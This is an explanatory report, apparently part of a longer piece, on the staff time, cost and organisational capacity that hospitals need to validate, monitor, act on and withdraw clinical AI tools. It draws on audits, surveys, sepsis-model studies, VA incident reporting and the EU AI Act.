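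*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies, lists unequal capacity for governance as one of four critical gaps in US hospital AI. A small rural hospital may need a data scientist for only a few hours a week, and few people want such a job. The hospital may also have to compete for candidates with large hospitals and technology companies, and anyone it hired would have few colleagues in their own field.

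Even a small hospital that found a good statistician would have too few patients to learn much from. If a tool catches a share p of n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A hospital with 1,000 stays a year and the sepsis rate above would have about 66 cases. If its model caught 33% of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, so after a full year the hospital couldn't tell whether the true figure was 25% or 40%. The independent test of the Epic model covered about 2,500 cases, which gives a margin of about two points.

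### What shared teams and outside validators can't see

Small hospitals could share a regional team of specialists or pay an outside service to validate their tools. Either could combine cases from many hospitals to detect problems that no small hospital could find alone. A regional team could also notice when one hospital has much worse results than the others.

Results from elsewhere may not apply locally, even when the software is identical. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with the same AI-assisted ultrasound tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators. That is between two and five correct answers out of five, so chance probably explains some of the variation. Still, a validator who tested the tool only on stored images would miss any differences between operators.

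An outside test of the AI also doesn't show whether local reviewers will catch its errors. Suppose a tool and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of cancers get past both, but if they miss the same cancers, 10% do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from mammography that cancers hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for AI, so the share missed by both is likely to be between these figures.

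The paper proposes that hospitals measure this overlap by having clinicians and the AI judge the same cases separately. Experts must also spend time establishing the right answer for each case. The hospital should repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the software. A regional team could choose the cases and do the statistics, but the hospital's own clinicians would have to make the judgements, because the audit partly tests them.

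Local staff also know things that may never reach a shared database, such as that the night shift uses an older scanner or that nurses on one ward have started ignoring the sepsis alert. A hospital that pays for outside statistical analysis therefore still needs someone on site who knows the tool, hears about such problems and can pass them on to people able to investigate.

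## Staff and money for monitoring AI across a hospital

An AI tool needs monitoring for as long as a hospital uses it. Some of the work happens once, before launch, but most of it recurs because the tool's performance can drift. Hospitals have published very few figures for how many hours this work takes. The press reported 115 hours for an audit at Stanford, but that is only about a third of the audit's total.

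### One tool from inventory to retest

Some hospitals use a tool that predicts which patients are likely to die within a year, so that doctors can ask them early what care they would want. The University of Pennsylvania Health System has one for cancer patients, according to *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a KFF Health News article in Scientific American.

A monitoring team would start by adding the tool to the hospital's inventory. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* recommends recording the tool's version, launch date, last review date, authorised users, the people responsible for it, and the source of its training and test data. The entry only has to be created once, but someone has to update it whenever the version changes.

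The team can list only the tools it knows about. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, has a committee that vets clinical AI. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that this committee may not know about AI inside a larger product if the vendor doesn't market it as an algorithm.

The next job is to test the tool on the hospital's own patients, even if a regulator has approved it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had a study that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

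The team also has to choose what to measure. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital. The model did well on the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. IHI recommends also tracking whether patients do better and whether clinicians use the tool as intended.

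Collecting predictions and outcomes is continuous work, and outcomes can arrive late. If a tool predicts death within a year, an audit in December can fully judge only the predictions from the previous December or earlier. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists late and sparse outcomes among the problems researchers still need to solve, along with how to decide which results should trigger action.

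The team then reviews the results on a schedule. At UW Health, each application has its own sub-committee, which keeps meeting for years after launch. A routine check at Penn showed that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of this decline, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one.

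When a review finds a decline like this, someone has to work out the cause. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of drift. In data drift, the information going into the tool changes, for instance when the hospital switches to a laboratory that reports results differently. In concept drift, the same information comes to mean something else. If a new treatment keeps patients alive for longer, test results that used to signal a high risk of death may now signal a moderate one. A tool's percentages can also become too high or too low even though it still ranks patients correctly. Adjusting the percentages may fix this, but concept drift may require a new model.

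Finally, the team retests the tool when the vendor updates it, because the earlier results belong to the old version.

| Work | How often |
|---|---|
| Add the tool to the inventory | Once, with a short update for each new version |
| Test it on local patients | Once before launch |
| Choose the measures | Once, with occasional changes |
| Collect predictions and outcomes | Continuously |
| Review the results | On a schedule, from weekly to yearly |
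| Investigate a problem | Whenever staff or a review find one |
| Retest | After each significant update |

Before buying an AI tool, a hospital should decide who will do the recurring work. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, recommends checking in advance that a hospital has enough data science capacity to test a model on site, review it for drift and recalibrate it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS hospital trust found gaps in staffing and monitoring while introducing AI tools, mainly one that detects fractures, and used those gaps to write a checklist for later projects.

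### The Stanford audit

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) give the best figures for local testing in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*. They audited two models that predict death within a year, one from the record-system company Epic and one built by Stanford. They tested Epic's model in primary care, on cancer wards and on general medical wards. Stanford's model covers only patients in hospital, so they tested it only on the wards.

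The researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. If the answer was no, the patient counted as high-risk. This was quicker than waiting to see which patients died, but it means the audit measured how well the models agreed with doctors' predictions, which are often wrong. In earlier studies, the question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died.

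The audit still found differences that a hospital would want to know about. On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged 27% of the patients whom doctors considered high-risk, and Stanford's flagged 89%. The comparison favours Stanford's model somewhat, because the doctors could see its flags when they judged each patient's risk. Among Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other", Epic's model flagged only two of the 22 who were high-risk. This is a reason to investigate further, but there are too few patients to prove that the model is unfair.

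The paper's detailed breakdown shows that the audit of the two models took 344 hours in total, with 145 in primary care, 111 in the general wards and 88 in the cancer wards. That is about 69 hours for each of the five combinations of model and setting. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and a co-author, told KFF Health News that the audit took 115 hours. The paper's abstract gives the same figure, which is the average per setting.

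The researchers estimate that repeating the audit would take less time, because they would already have the computer code and the slides. It would take an average of 75 hours per setting, or about 45 hours for each model in each setting.

Analysing the data took the most time, an average of 48 hours per setting. Getting answers from doctors also took a lot of work. In primary care, the team spent 25 hours on requests and another 26 organising chocolates as an incentive, while the doctors spent about six hours answering. Of the 79 doctors, 70 replied. On the cancer wards, the team had answers for 225 hospital stays but could use only 150 to test Epic's model, because the rest were missing a record number, a prediction or other data.

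A routine audit could skip some of this work, such as an eight-hour survey of the people who would decide whether to use the models. But the 344 hours don't include fixing problems or monitoring the models afterwards.

The audit took eight to ten months, although the 344 hours of work would take one person only about nine weeks full-time. Much of the delay came from waiting for replies and from people's other duties. If a vendor updates a tool every six months, an audit this slow will describe a version that the hospital no longer uses.

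### A template change at UW Health

In summer 2024, UW Health introduced an AI scribe from the company Abridge to 20 clinicians, before a larger trial. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) report in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* that the hospital simplified its note template. The old template automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician had entered during the visit, as a reminder to document each one. The new template left the list out because the AI was already writing an assessment and plan.

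Diagnosis codes and notes then stopped matching. Some notes mentioned a diagnosis missing from the visit's list, and some lists included one that the note never mentioned. Average coding accuracy fell from 79% to 35%. UW Health put an automatic list of diagnoses back into the template and retrained its clinicians, and accuracy returned to 80%.

The immediate risks were refused insurance claims and records that understated how ill patients were. Afshar and colleagues don't report any harm to patients. The AI had probably not got worse. A test of the scribe alone could have missed the problem, because it came from how the scribe, the template and the clinicians worked together.

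People found the problem by reading the records of 797 visits. The hospital also had an automated system that monitored three measures for drift: how often clinicians used the scribe, how long they spent in notes and how much they worked outside clinic hours. Around the time of the template change, use fell by about 7 percentage points and time in notes rose by about 26 minutes per eight-hour day. But the 95% confidence intervals for the changes in all three measures included zero, so none would have triggered an alarm. The measures also didn't track whether the diagnoses were right.

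Professional coders spent 598 hours checking diagnoses by hand. If all those hours fell within the 15 weeks before the trial, checking for 20 clinicians took the equivalent of one full-time coder. At the same rate, the 66 clinicians in the trial would have needed about 2,000 hours of checking over a similar period.

Afshar and colleagues decided they couldn't keep this up, so they built a language model to do the checking. Its overall scores closely followed the coders' scores. For the ten most common diagnoses, 88% of the codes it assigned were correct, but it missed about a third of the codes it should have found. A hospital that relies on a checker like this saves coders' time but has a second AI system to monitor. Shah told KFF Health News he had doubts about using models to monitor models, asking, "How many more people are we going to need?"

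UW Health's team also held weekly reviews, partly to find clinicians who weren't using the scribe much and encourage them to use it more. This makes good use of expensive licences, but it isn't safety work. A hospital that budgets for "AI monitoring" should separate the two, or time meant for finding errors may go into promoting the tool.

### Published costs

There don't seem to be published figures for the total hours a hospital spends each year monitoring one AI tool, the number of FTEs a monitoring team needs, or the cost of investigating a fault or retesting after an update. Liao and colleagues describe UW Health's governance in detail, including ten deployments and two retirements, but give no staff hours or budget. The Stanford and UW Health figures cover only parts of the work, and both come from academic centres with their own data scientists.

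Wang and Wang found no complete estimate of what hospital AI costs after launch. They cite a 2026 review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, in which only 57% reported operating costs and 28% reported the cost of introducing the tool. Evaluations that omit these costs understate what a tool costs.

The nursing handover system in Taiwan is one of the few with a published running cost. The language model cost between $1,871 and $2,464 a month, or roughly $22,000 to $30,000 a year. The study did not measure monitoring work, which could easily cost more than the model. In the United States, one half-time data scientist would probably cost more.

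Shah asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. The figure was hypothetical, not an estimate.

### A hypothetical hospital with 40 tools

Suppose a hospital has 40 AI tools, and monitoring each one takes 100 hours a year. The total is 4,000 hours, or the work of about 2.2 full-time employees at 1,800 hours each. If a full-time employee costs $150,000 a year including benefits, the hospital will spend about $330,000 a year.

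All of these numbers are assumptions. But 100 hours is not extravagant if the 45 hours for a repeat of the Stanford audit is anything to go by. Suppose the 100 hours consist of 30 for collecting data, 25 for scheduled reviews and investigations, and 45 for a full retest after one update a year. The total is then

hours = N × (30 + 25 + 45u)

where N is the number of tools and u is the number of updates each tool gets in a year.

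Update frequency affects staffing the most. With 40 tools, one more update a year for each tool adds 1,800 hours of work, or one full-time job. The hospital needs 5.2 FTEs instead of 2.2 if vendors update every tool quarterly, and 13.2 if they update monthly. Hospitals are unlikely to pay for that many staff, so they would test minor updates and low-risk tools less thoroughly, or not at all.

Shared infrastructure saves less time than one might expect because staff have to maintain it. Suppose a hospital builds one platform that collects data for all of its tools. The platform takes 500 hours a year to maintain and cuts annual data collection from 30 hours per tool to 10. With 40 tools, the hospital saves 800 hours of data collection, or 300 after maintenance. With fewer than 25 tools, maintaining the platform would take more time than it saved.

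The platform is more useful to a group of hospitals than to a single hospital. If five hospitals use the same 40 tools and each monitors them alone, they need 20,000 hours in total. If one platform can serve all five with no extra work, they need 14,900. They could cut this to 7,700 by retesting each update once for the whole group.

| Situation, with 40 tools | Hours a year | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
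| One hospital, yearly updates | 4,000 | 2.2 |
| One hospital, yearly updates, shared platform | 3,700 | 2.1 |
| One hospital, quarterly updates | 9,400 | 5.2 |
| Five hospitals working separately, yearly updates | 20,000 | 11.1 |
| Five hospitals, one platform, each does its own retests | 14,900 | 8.3 |
| Five hospitals, one platform, one retest for the group | 7,700 | 4.3 |

Retesting once for the group would save four FTEs, but the group wouldn't know whether the update worked equally well at every hospital. As a compromise, the group could do the full retest at one hospital and a short check at the other four.

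The 2.2 FTEs would also be spread across more than two or three people. IHI reports that some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each tool. With 40 tools, that makes 120 roles, although one person could fill several. If the three share the work equally, each has about 33 hours a year per tool, or roughly 40 minutes a week. A clinician could easily lose that time to patient care unless it is protected.

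The example leaves out first-time testing and case-level review. At 69 hours per tool, testing ten new tools a year would add 690 hours, or about 0.4 FTEs. Case-level review can take far more time than monitoring. The nurses at the three hospitals in Taiwan spent roughly 3,000 hours in one month checking drafts from one tool, compared with 4,000 hours a year to monitor 40 tools. A hospital that cuts its monitoring team therefore won't save much money.

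### What US hospitals report

In the American Hospital Association's annual survey of information technology in US hospitals, 71% of the hospitals that answered in 2024 were using predictive AI in their record systems, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals using it, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. For evaluation or monitoring after launch, they were 79% and 58%.

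McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports lower figures from the 2023 survey. Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The difference depends mostly on which answers are counted. The survey asked hospitals whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models. If "some" and "few" count, the 2023 figures are 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. If only "all" and "most" count, they are 63% and 44%, almost the same as Nong's, so her team probably used the stricter definition. Slightly different handling of missing answers could explain the remaining two-point gap in accuracy.

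On the stricter definition, evaluation for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% between 2023 and 2024, and evaluation for bias rose from 44% to 57%. But rates differed widely between types of hospital in 2024. The last three columns of the table give the share of AI-using hospitals that did the work for all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are small and mostly remote.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
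|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a larger system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Belonging to a hospital system seems to affect monitoring more than a hospital's size does. Hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to monitor most of their models after launch, while large hospitals were 12 points more likely than small ones. Systems can spread the cost of a data scientist over several hospitals, as in the five-hospital example.

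However, the survey question covered evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its parent company had tested the model on patients elsewhere. This might also explain why for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains, have such high figures.

The survey did not cover staff hours or the quality of the work, so a hospital that looked at one month of results after launch could give the same answer as one with a weekly review. According to Scientific American, Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, told an agency panel that he did not believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. He may have been exaggerating, but his remark is compatible with 82% of hospitals reporting some kind of accuracy check.

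The survey usually went to the chief information officer or whoever knew most about the hospital's technology, yet 18% of respondents answered "don't know" about monitoring after launch. Most hospitals (74%) said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating their models. Several groups may be checking the models carefully, or each may assume that another is doing it. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described monitoring in health care as fragmented and undervalued.

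Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. The analysts weighted the results to correct for this, but hospitals with weak monitoring may still have been less willing to reply. The figures are also two years old and cover only predictive models, not AI scribes or AI-drafted messages.

### Clinicians' role after launch

Hospitals can monitor a tool's statistics without asking the clinicians who use it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but no study reported a formal way for them to oversee the tool after launch.

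Human oversight doesn't always end when AI software goes live. At UW Health, clinicians sit on the sub-committees that monitor its tools. Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, therefore goes too far in concluding that oversight "vanishes" after launch. His article doesn't name the review it draws on, so readers can't check how its researchers chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight. A paper about building and launching a tool may also leave out what the hospital did later. Wang and Wang's review, which also happens to cover 12 deployments, includes UW Health's scribe and its weekly reviews.

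Still, published accounts of monitoring appear to be rare. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs or how organisations oversee it after development. Few followed a tool in live use, and most of the evidence came from high-income countries, much of it from radiology. They did not search for hospitals' internal reports, where a lot of routine monitoring is probably recorded. IHI says that most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring, and that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

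## Whether staff can act on alerts and reported faults

Monitoring protects patients only if staff can act on the results. When the AI flags a patient, a nurse or doctor needs to respond, usually within hours. Correcting or stopping a faulty tool requires someone with authority over the software, and often the vendor's help, so a hospital can be good at responding to flagged patients but bad at dealing with faulty tools, or the reverse.

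Long before they had AI, hospitals had teams for patients who suddenly get worse. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes rapid response systems, in which one part detects these patients and another, often a dedicated team, treats them. An AI warning tool improves only detection. If the team is already busy all day, the extra alerts may go unanswered.

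### 400 patients and eight hours

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to watch 400 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate that day. The tool's sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20. Its specificity is 90%, so it also wrongly flags 38 of the other 380. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to assess each flagged patient, assessing all 54 takes 13.5 hours.

The response team has eight hours, enough to answer 32 of the 54 alerts, so the condition V × L ≤ C is not met and the coverage ratio is 0.59. If the team chooses the 32 alerts at random, it will reach about 9.5 of the 16 deteriorating patients on average.

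The hospital could instead raise the alert threshold, the score at which the tool flags a patient. Suppose this lowers sensitivity to 65% and raises specificity to 95%. The tool then produces 32 alerts, 13 of them true, and the team can answer all 32.

| Situation | Alerts | Answered | Deteriorating patients reached | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, 13.5 hours of staff time | 54 | 54 | 16 | 4 |
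| Lower threshold, 8 hours, answered at random | 54 | 32 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Higher threshold, 8 hours | 32 | 32 | 13 | 7 |

So with eight hours of staff time, the setting that detects fewer sick patients helps more of them. This happens because most patients won't deteriorate. With N patients, D of whom will,

alerts = D × sensitivity + (N − D) × (1 − specificity)

Losing one percentage point of specificity adds 3.8 alerts here, or almost an hour of work. Gaining one point of sensitivity adds only 0.2.

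At the higher threshold, the tool misses three patients whom it would otherwise have flagged, so no alert prompts the team to look for them. With another 5.5 hours of staff time, the hospital could return to the lower threshold and reach all 16 patients. Finding the three extra patients would take nearly two hours each, compared with 37 minutes each for the first 13. Two hours of a nurse's time may still be justified for a condition that can kill within a day.

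The team could also keep the lower threshold and answer the highest scores first. If all 54 alerts came in at once, it would reach the same 13 patients and have a list of the others in case it found time. But alerts arrive throughout the day, and nobody knows at ten in the morning whether a higher score will come in at three. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it can leave the team idle on a quiet day and overloaded on a busy one.

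Fifteen minutes covers only the assessment. If each of the 13 deteriorating patients needs another half hour of the team's time, the total rises from eight hours to 14.5, so even the higher threshold produces too much work.

### Predictions when staff time is limited

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tests a real model under similar limits. The model predicts which intensive care patients will die within 30 days. On records from the same database that were not used to build it, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients to identify 90% of those who died. When it could flag only ten of every 100, it identified 52%. Those ten included five or six patients who died, and the 27 with the next highest risk included about four.

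On an outside database, the model had to flag 75 of every 100 patients to find 90% of the deaths. When it flagged 10 of every 100, it found only 34%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will bring the same workload or benefit as it did where it was built.

Stanford researchers simulated how staff limits affect advance care planning, the early conversations about care that models predicting death within a year are meant to prompt. They simulated 5,000 days, with about nine admissions a day, using the records of 178 patients whose suitability for these conversations a palliative care nurse had judged. They measured benefit as savings in later health care costs, which is a convenient measure, but saving money isn't the main reason to have these conversations.

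If staff had time for only one suitable patient a day, the hospital got just under half of the benefit it would have had with unlimited staff time. With time for five, it got almost all of that benefit, because few days had four or more suitable patients.

Some patients also went home before staff could finish planning with them. More than half of hospital stays lasted three days or less, and it can take days to find a time when the family can come. The hospital got about 75% of the possible benefit if planning took two days on average, and about 63% if it took four. An outpatient service that completed half of the missed conversations after discharge added more benefit than giving staff time to see one more inpatient a day, whatever capacity the hospital started with.

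The simulation probably understates the effect of a staff shortage. It limited how many suitable patients staff could see each day, but patients the model flagged by mistake didn't count towards the limit. In the 400-patient example, false alerts take up most of the team's time.

*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares models that predict which surgical patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the simulation, a provider sees only the highest-risk patients, up to a daily maximum. The paper also considers when predictions become available. Some models give them as soon as the operation ends, and others only on the day of discharge. A slightly less accurate model could be more useful if it gave staff several days to act instead of a few hours.

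Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) says a model's usefulness depends on three things: its output, the treatment that output leads to, and the capacity to act. Michael Pfeffer, Stanford Health Care's chief information and digital officer, said a hospital shouldn't pay to scan every patient for a disease if it doesn't have the appointments to manage the cases it finds (Becker's Health IT, 2026).

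### What replaced the original Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals no longer use the version of the Epic Sepsis Model that caught 33% of cases in a 2021 test. Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can tune to its own past patients. The original used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They compared the versions by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, and the original had 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch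 60% of cases, the new version raised roughly three to seven false alarms for every true one, compared with six to 13 for the original.

The new version is a clear improvement, but it can still leave staff with a lot of work. Based on the published figures, it would flag about 50 patients a day at the University of Michigan and about 14 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, although both saw about 270 patients a day. At 15 minutes per flagged patient, reviews would take nearly 13 hours a day at Michigan and three and a half at MetroHealth. Michigan's hospital is a referral centre with more complex patients, whose sepsis is probably harder to predict. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, so neither hospital could safely copy the other's setting.

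These figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted both ways at three Boston-area hospitals, where the new version was running without showing staff its scores. There were six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. The AUC was 0.86 for patients and 0.62 for predictions. The hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients. Doing so would probably have improved it.

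Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms muted later correct alerts. This may matter less in practice, because a nurse who answered the first alert might still be watching the patient, but muting is more dangerous when nobody had time to answer it.

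Staff may also have little time to respond. The median warning in Boston was two hours among patients whom the model flagged before they developed sepsis, and a quarter of them had 45 minutes or less. If each alert takes 15 minutes, one queued behind ten others waits two and a half hours. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

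According to Wong and colleagues, reported accuracy has generally been better for some other sepsis tools, such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, than for Epic's new version. Those results come from different hospitals and patients, so the comparison is rough. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version's alerts saved lives.

Epic reported that 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the 2021 test. Some may have had good reasons, but published evidence that a tool performs badly doesn't lead every organisation to replace it.

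### From a clinician's report to the off switch

Suppose on a Friday night, a nurse notices a sepsis score close to zero for a patient who is obviously very ill. An update to the laboratory's software has stopped test results from reaching the model. The nurse has to suspect the tool and report it. Whoever reads the report has to realise that AI was involved and find someone who can check other patients' scores. That person has to reach a manager with the authority to suspend the tool, and the manager may need a technician to switch it off. Then someone has to tell every ward that the score has been suspended and what to do instead.

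A fault that produces ten wrong scores a day will produce about 25 by Monday morning, and could produce 300 if the report waits for a monthly committee.

Staff may not report AI's role in a problem. MedStar Health, a US health system, lets staff indicate in its safety reporting system that AI may have contributed. At an event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors centre, called this a "weak solution" because staff may blame something else. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a similar flag. Duke also has an inbox for AI problems that aren't safety incidents, and clinicians who understand AI help to investigate. AHRQ recommends that hospitals define what counts as an AI-related safety event and train risk managers to recognise when AI may have contributed to harm.

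The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system, had no such category. It gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they can use with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal app, 79 of which were clinical, mostly for writing notes. The inspectors searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI.

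The chat tools may still have caused errors. If a tool left a drug allergy out of a summary and the patient then received that drug, staff might report only a medication error. The AI lead at the VA's patient safety centre told the inspectors that a safety manager could classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify the AI's role. Even if someone traced an error to a chat tool, the VA had no way to find other notes that staff had written with it.

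The VA had also classified its AI scribe as high-impact, which meant testing it before launch and monitoring it afterwards. It did not classify the chat tools this way, although staff used them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised users' responsibility. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level."

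After the inspector general published a preliminary warning in January 2026, the VA added patient safety staff to an AI committee and began work on an AI category for incident reports. The final report, in June, recommended that the VA define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permissible, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to those tools, and include AI in its existing safety programmes. The VA agreed to the last two recommendations, agreed only in principle to the first, and set a target of April 2027 for all three.

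### Who is on call, and what the vendor must do

Little published evidence seems to exist on whom hospitals have on call for AI faults. An IT technician working overnight can restart a server but may not know whether a sepsis score makes clinical sense. The doctor on duty may know this but usually can't switch the tool off across the hospital. Wang and Wang point out that even when a dashboard flags a problem, hospitals still need staff time, authority and vendor cooperation to solve it.

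The person on call also needs a quick way to distinguish a fault from an ordinary miss. At the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, Epic's new model misses 40% of sepsis cases even when it works normally, so one low score in a very sick patient is weak evidence of a fault. But if the model has received no laboratory results from any ward since Friday afternoon, the tool is broken.

Often only the vendor can find the cause of a fault. The hospital needs the vendor to explain what changed in the last update, restore the previous version if necessary, and warn other hospitals that may have the same fault. In draft guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to be particularly vigilant after a software update or a change of scanner.

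Hospitals also have to decide which problems to report to vendors. Morozov, a speaker at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, called the connection with vendors crucial, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026). Investigating every AI finding that a radiologist rejects would take too long. A cluster of rejections from one scanner is a better reason to call the vendor than a single rejection.

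The contract affects how quickly the vendor responds. At the event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani said that companies selling record systems typically have "hold-harmless" clauses, which leave the hospital with the liability, and that something similar is happening with AI. A vendor that is not liable for a missed sepsis case has less reason to respond quickly when staff report a fault outside working hours.

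### Working without the tool

When a hospital switches off an AI tool, staff have to do its work. If the three Taiwanese hospitals lost their AI handover system, for example, their nurses would need an extra 474 to 981 hours a month to write the documents by hand. This range is based on Chen and colleagues' estimate of the time the system saves, which is probably too low. A hospital without enough spare staff time will be reluctant to switch off a tool, even when it has good reason to.

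Hospitals can come to depend on even a weak tool. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model without showing staff the scores, but they couldn't because the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

When a department can no longer use an AI tool, the fallback is sometimes another AI tool. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* covers eight NHS radiotherapy departments, most of which use AI to outline organs on scans so that staff can plan treatment around them. Several had to change tools because the vendor Mirada left the market, and one used three tools in three consecutive years. The researchers said it was not feasible to return departments to manual outlining for a comparison. Each new tool needs its own testing and training, but only two departments reported an audit after adopting AI.

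Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, surveyed staff at an NHS trust two months after it withdrew a tool that prioritised chest X-rays. Only 40 of 187 people replied, and 35% of them reported a logistical burden. In earlier surveys, 52% had reported one soon after the tool's introduction and 26% late in its use. The rise from 26% to 35% could easily be chance, since 14 people reported a burden in each of those two surveys.

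Some staff said the X-ray service had become less efficient, while others were relieved, and 70% still thought AI benefited patients. One of the five respondents who report X-rays had grown reliant on the tool. Packer and colleagues propose that hospitals assess the effects before withdrawing a tool, phase it out gradually and support staff afterwards. Gradual withdrawal is suitable when a contract ends in six months, but not when a tool suddenly starts missing collapsed lungs, so hospitals also need a fallback that staff can use immediately.

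In *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026) followed a chatbot at a government hospital in Southeast Asia with about 2,000 beds. Staff used it on their phones to look up guidelines, drug information and, most often, duty rosters. In an earlier pilot in the emergency department, it had cut the time to find roster information from two or three minutes to five or ten seconds.

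The chatbot went live across the hospital in December 2023. Around July 2024, the hospital moved its rosters to a new app that could not connect to the chatbot, partly because of government security rules. Many users could no longer find the right person to contact. An outside IT agency also had to approve every upload of hospital data and could not keep up with the requests. The team in charge of the chatbot knew about the roster problem and had tried to prevent it, but had no authority over the new app or the security rules.

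The hospital shut the chatbot down on 28 February 2025, after reviewing the costs and finding that few people used it. The chatbot had lost the current rosters about seven months earlier. Staff moved to the roster app and other systems the hospital already had, so they didn't have to go back to working by hand. Wang and Wang found no other direct evidence of a hospital permanently retiring this kind of administrative AI.

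## Legal duties and numerical limits on review work

Many rules on clinical AI require a person to oversee it, and some require that person to be trained. None of the main rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of outputs per reviewer. Other areas of medicine do have numerical limits. US laboratories must cap the number of cervical smears one person screens in a day, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limits how many operations an anaesthetist can direct at once.

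### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets human oversight duties for developers in one article and for organisations that use AI in another. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

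Article 26 requires users such as hospitals to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and "the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

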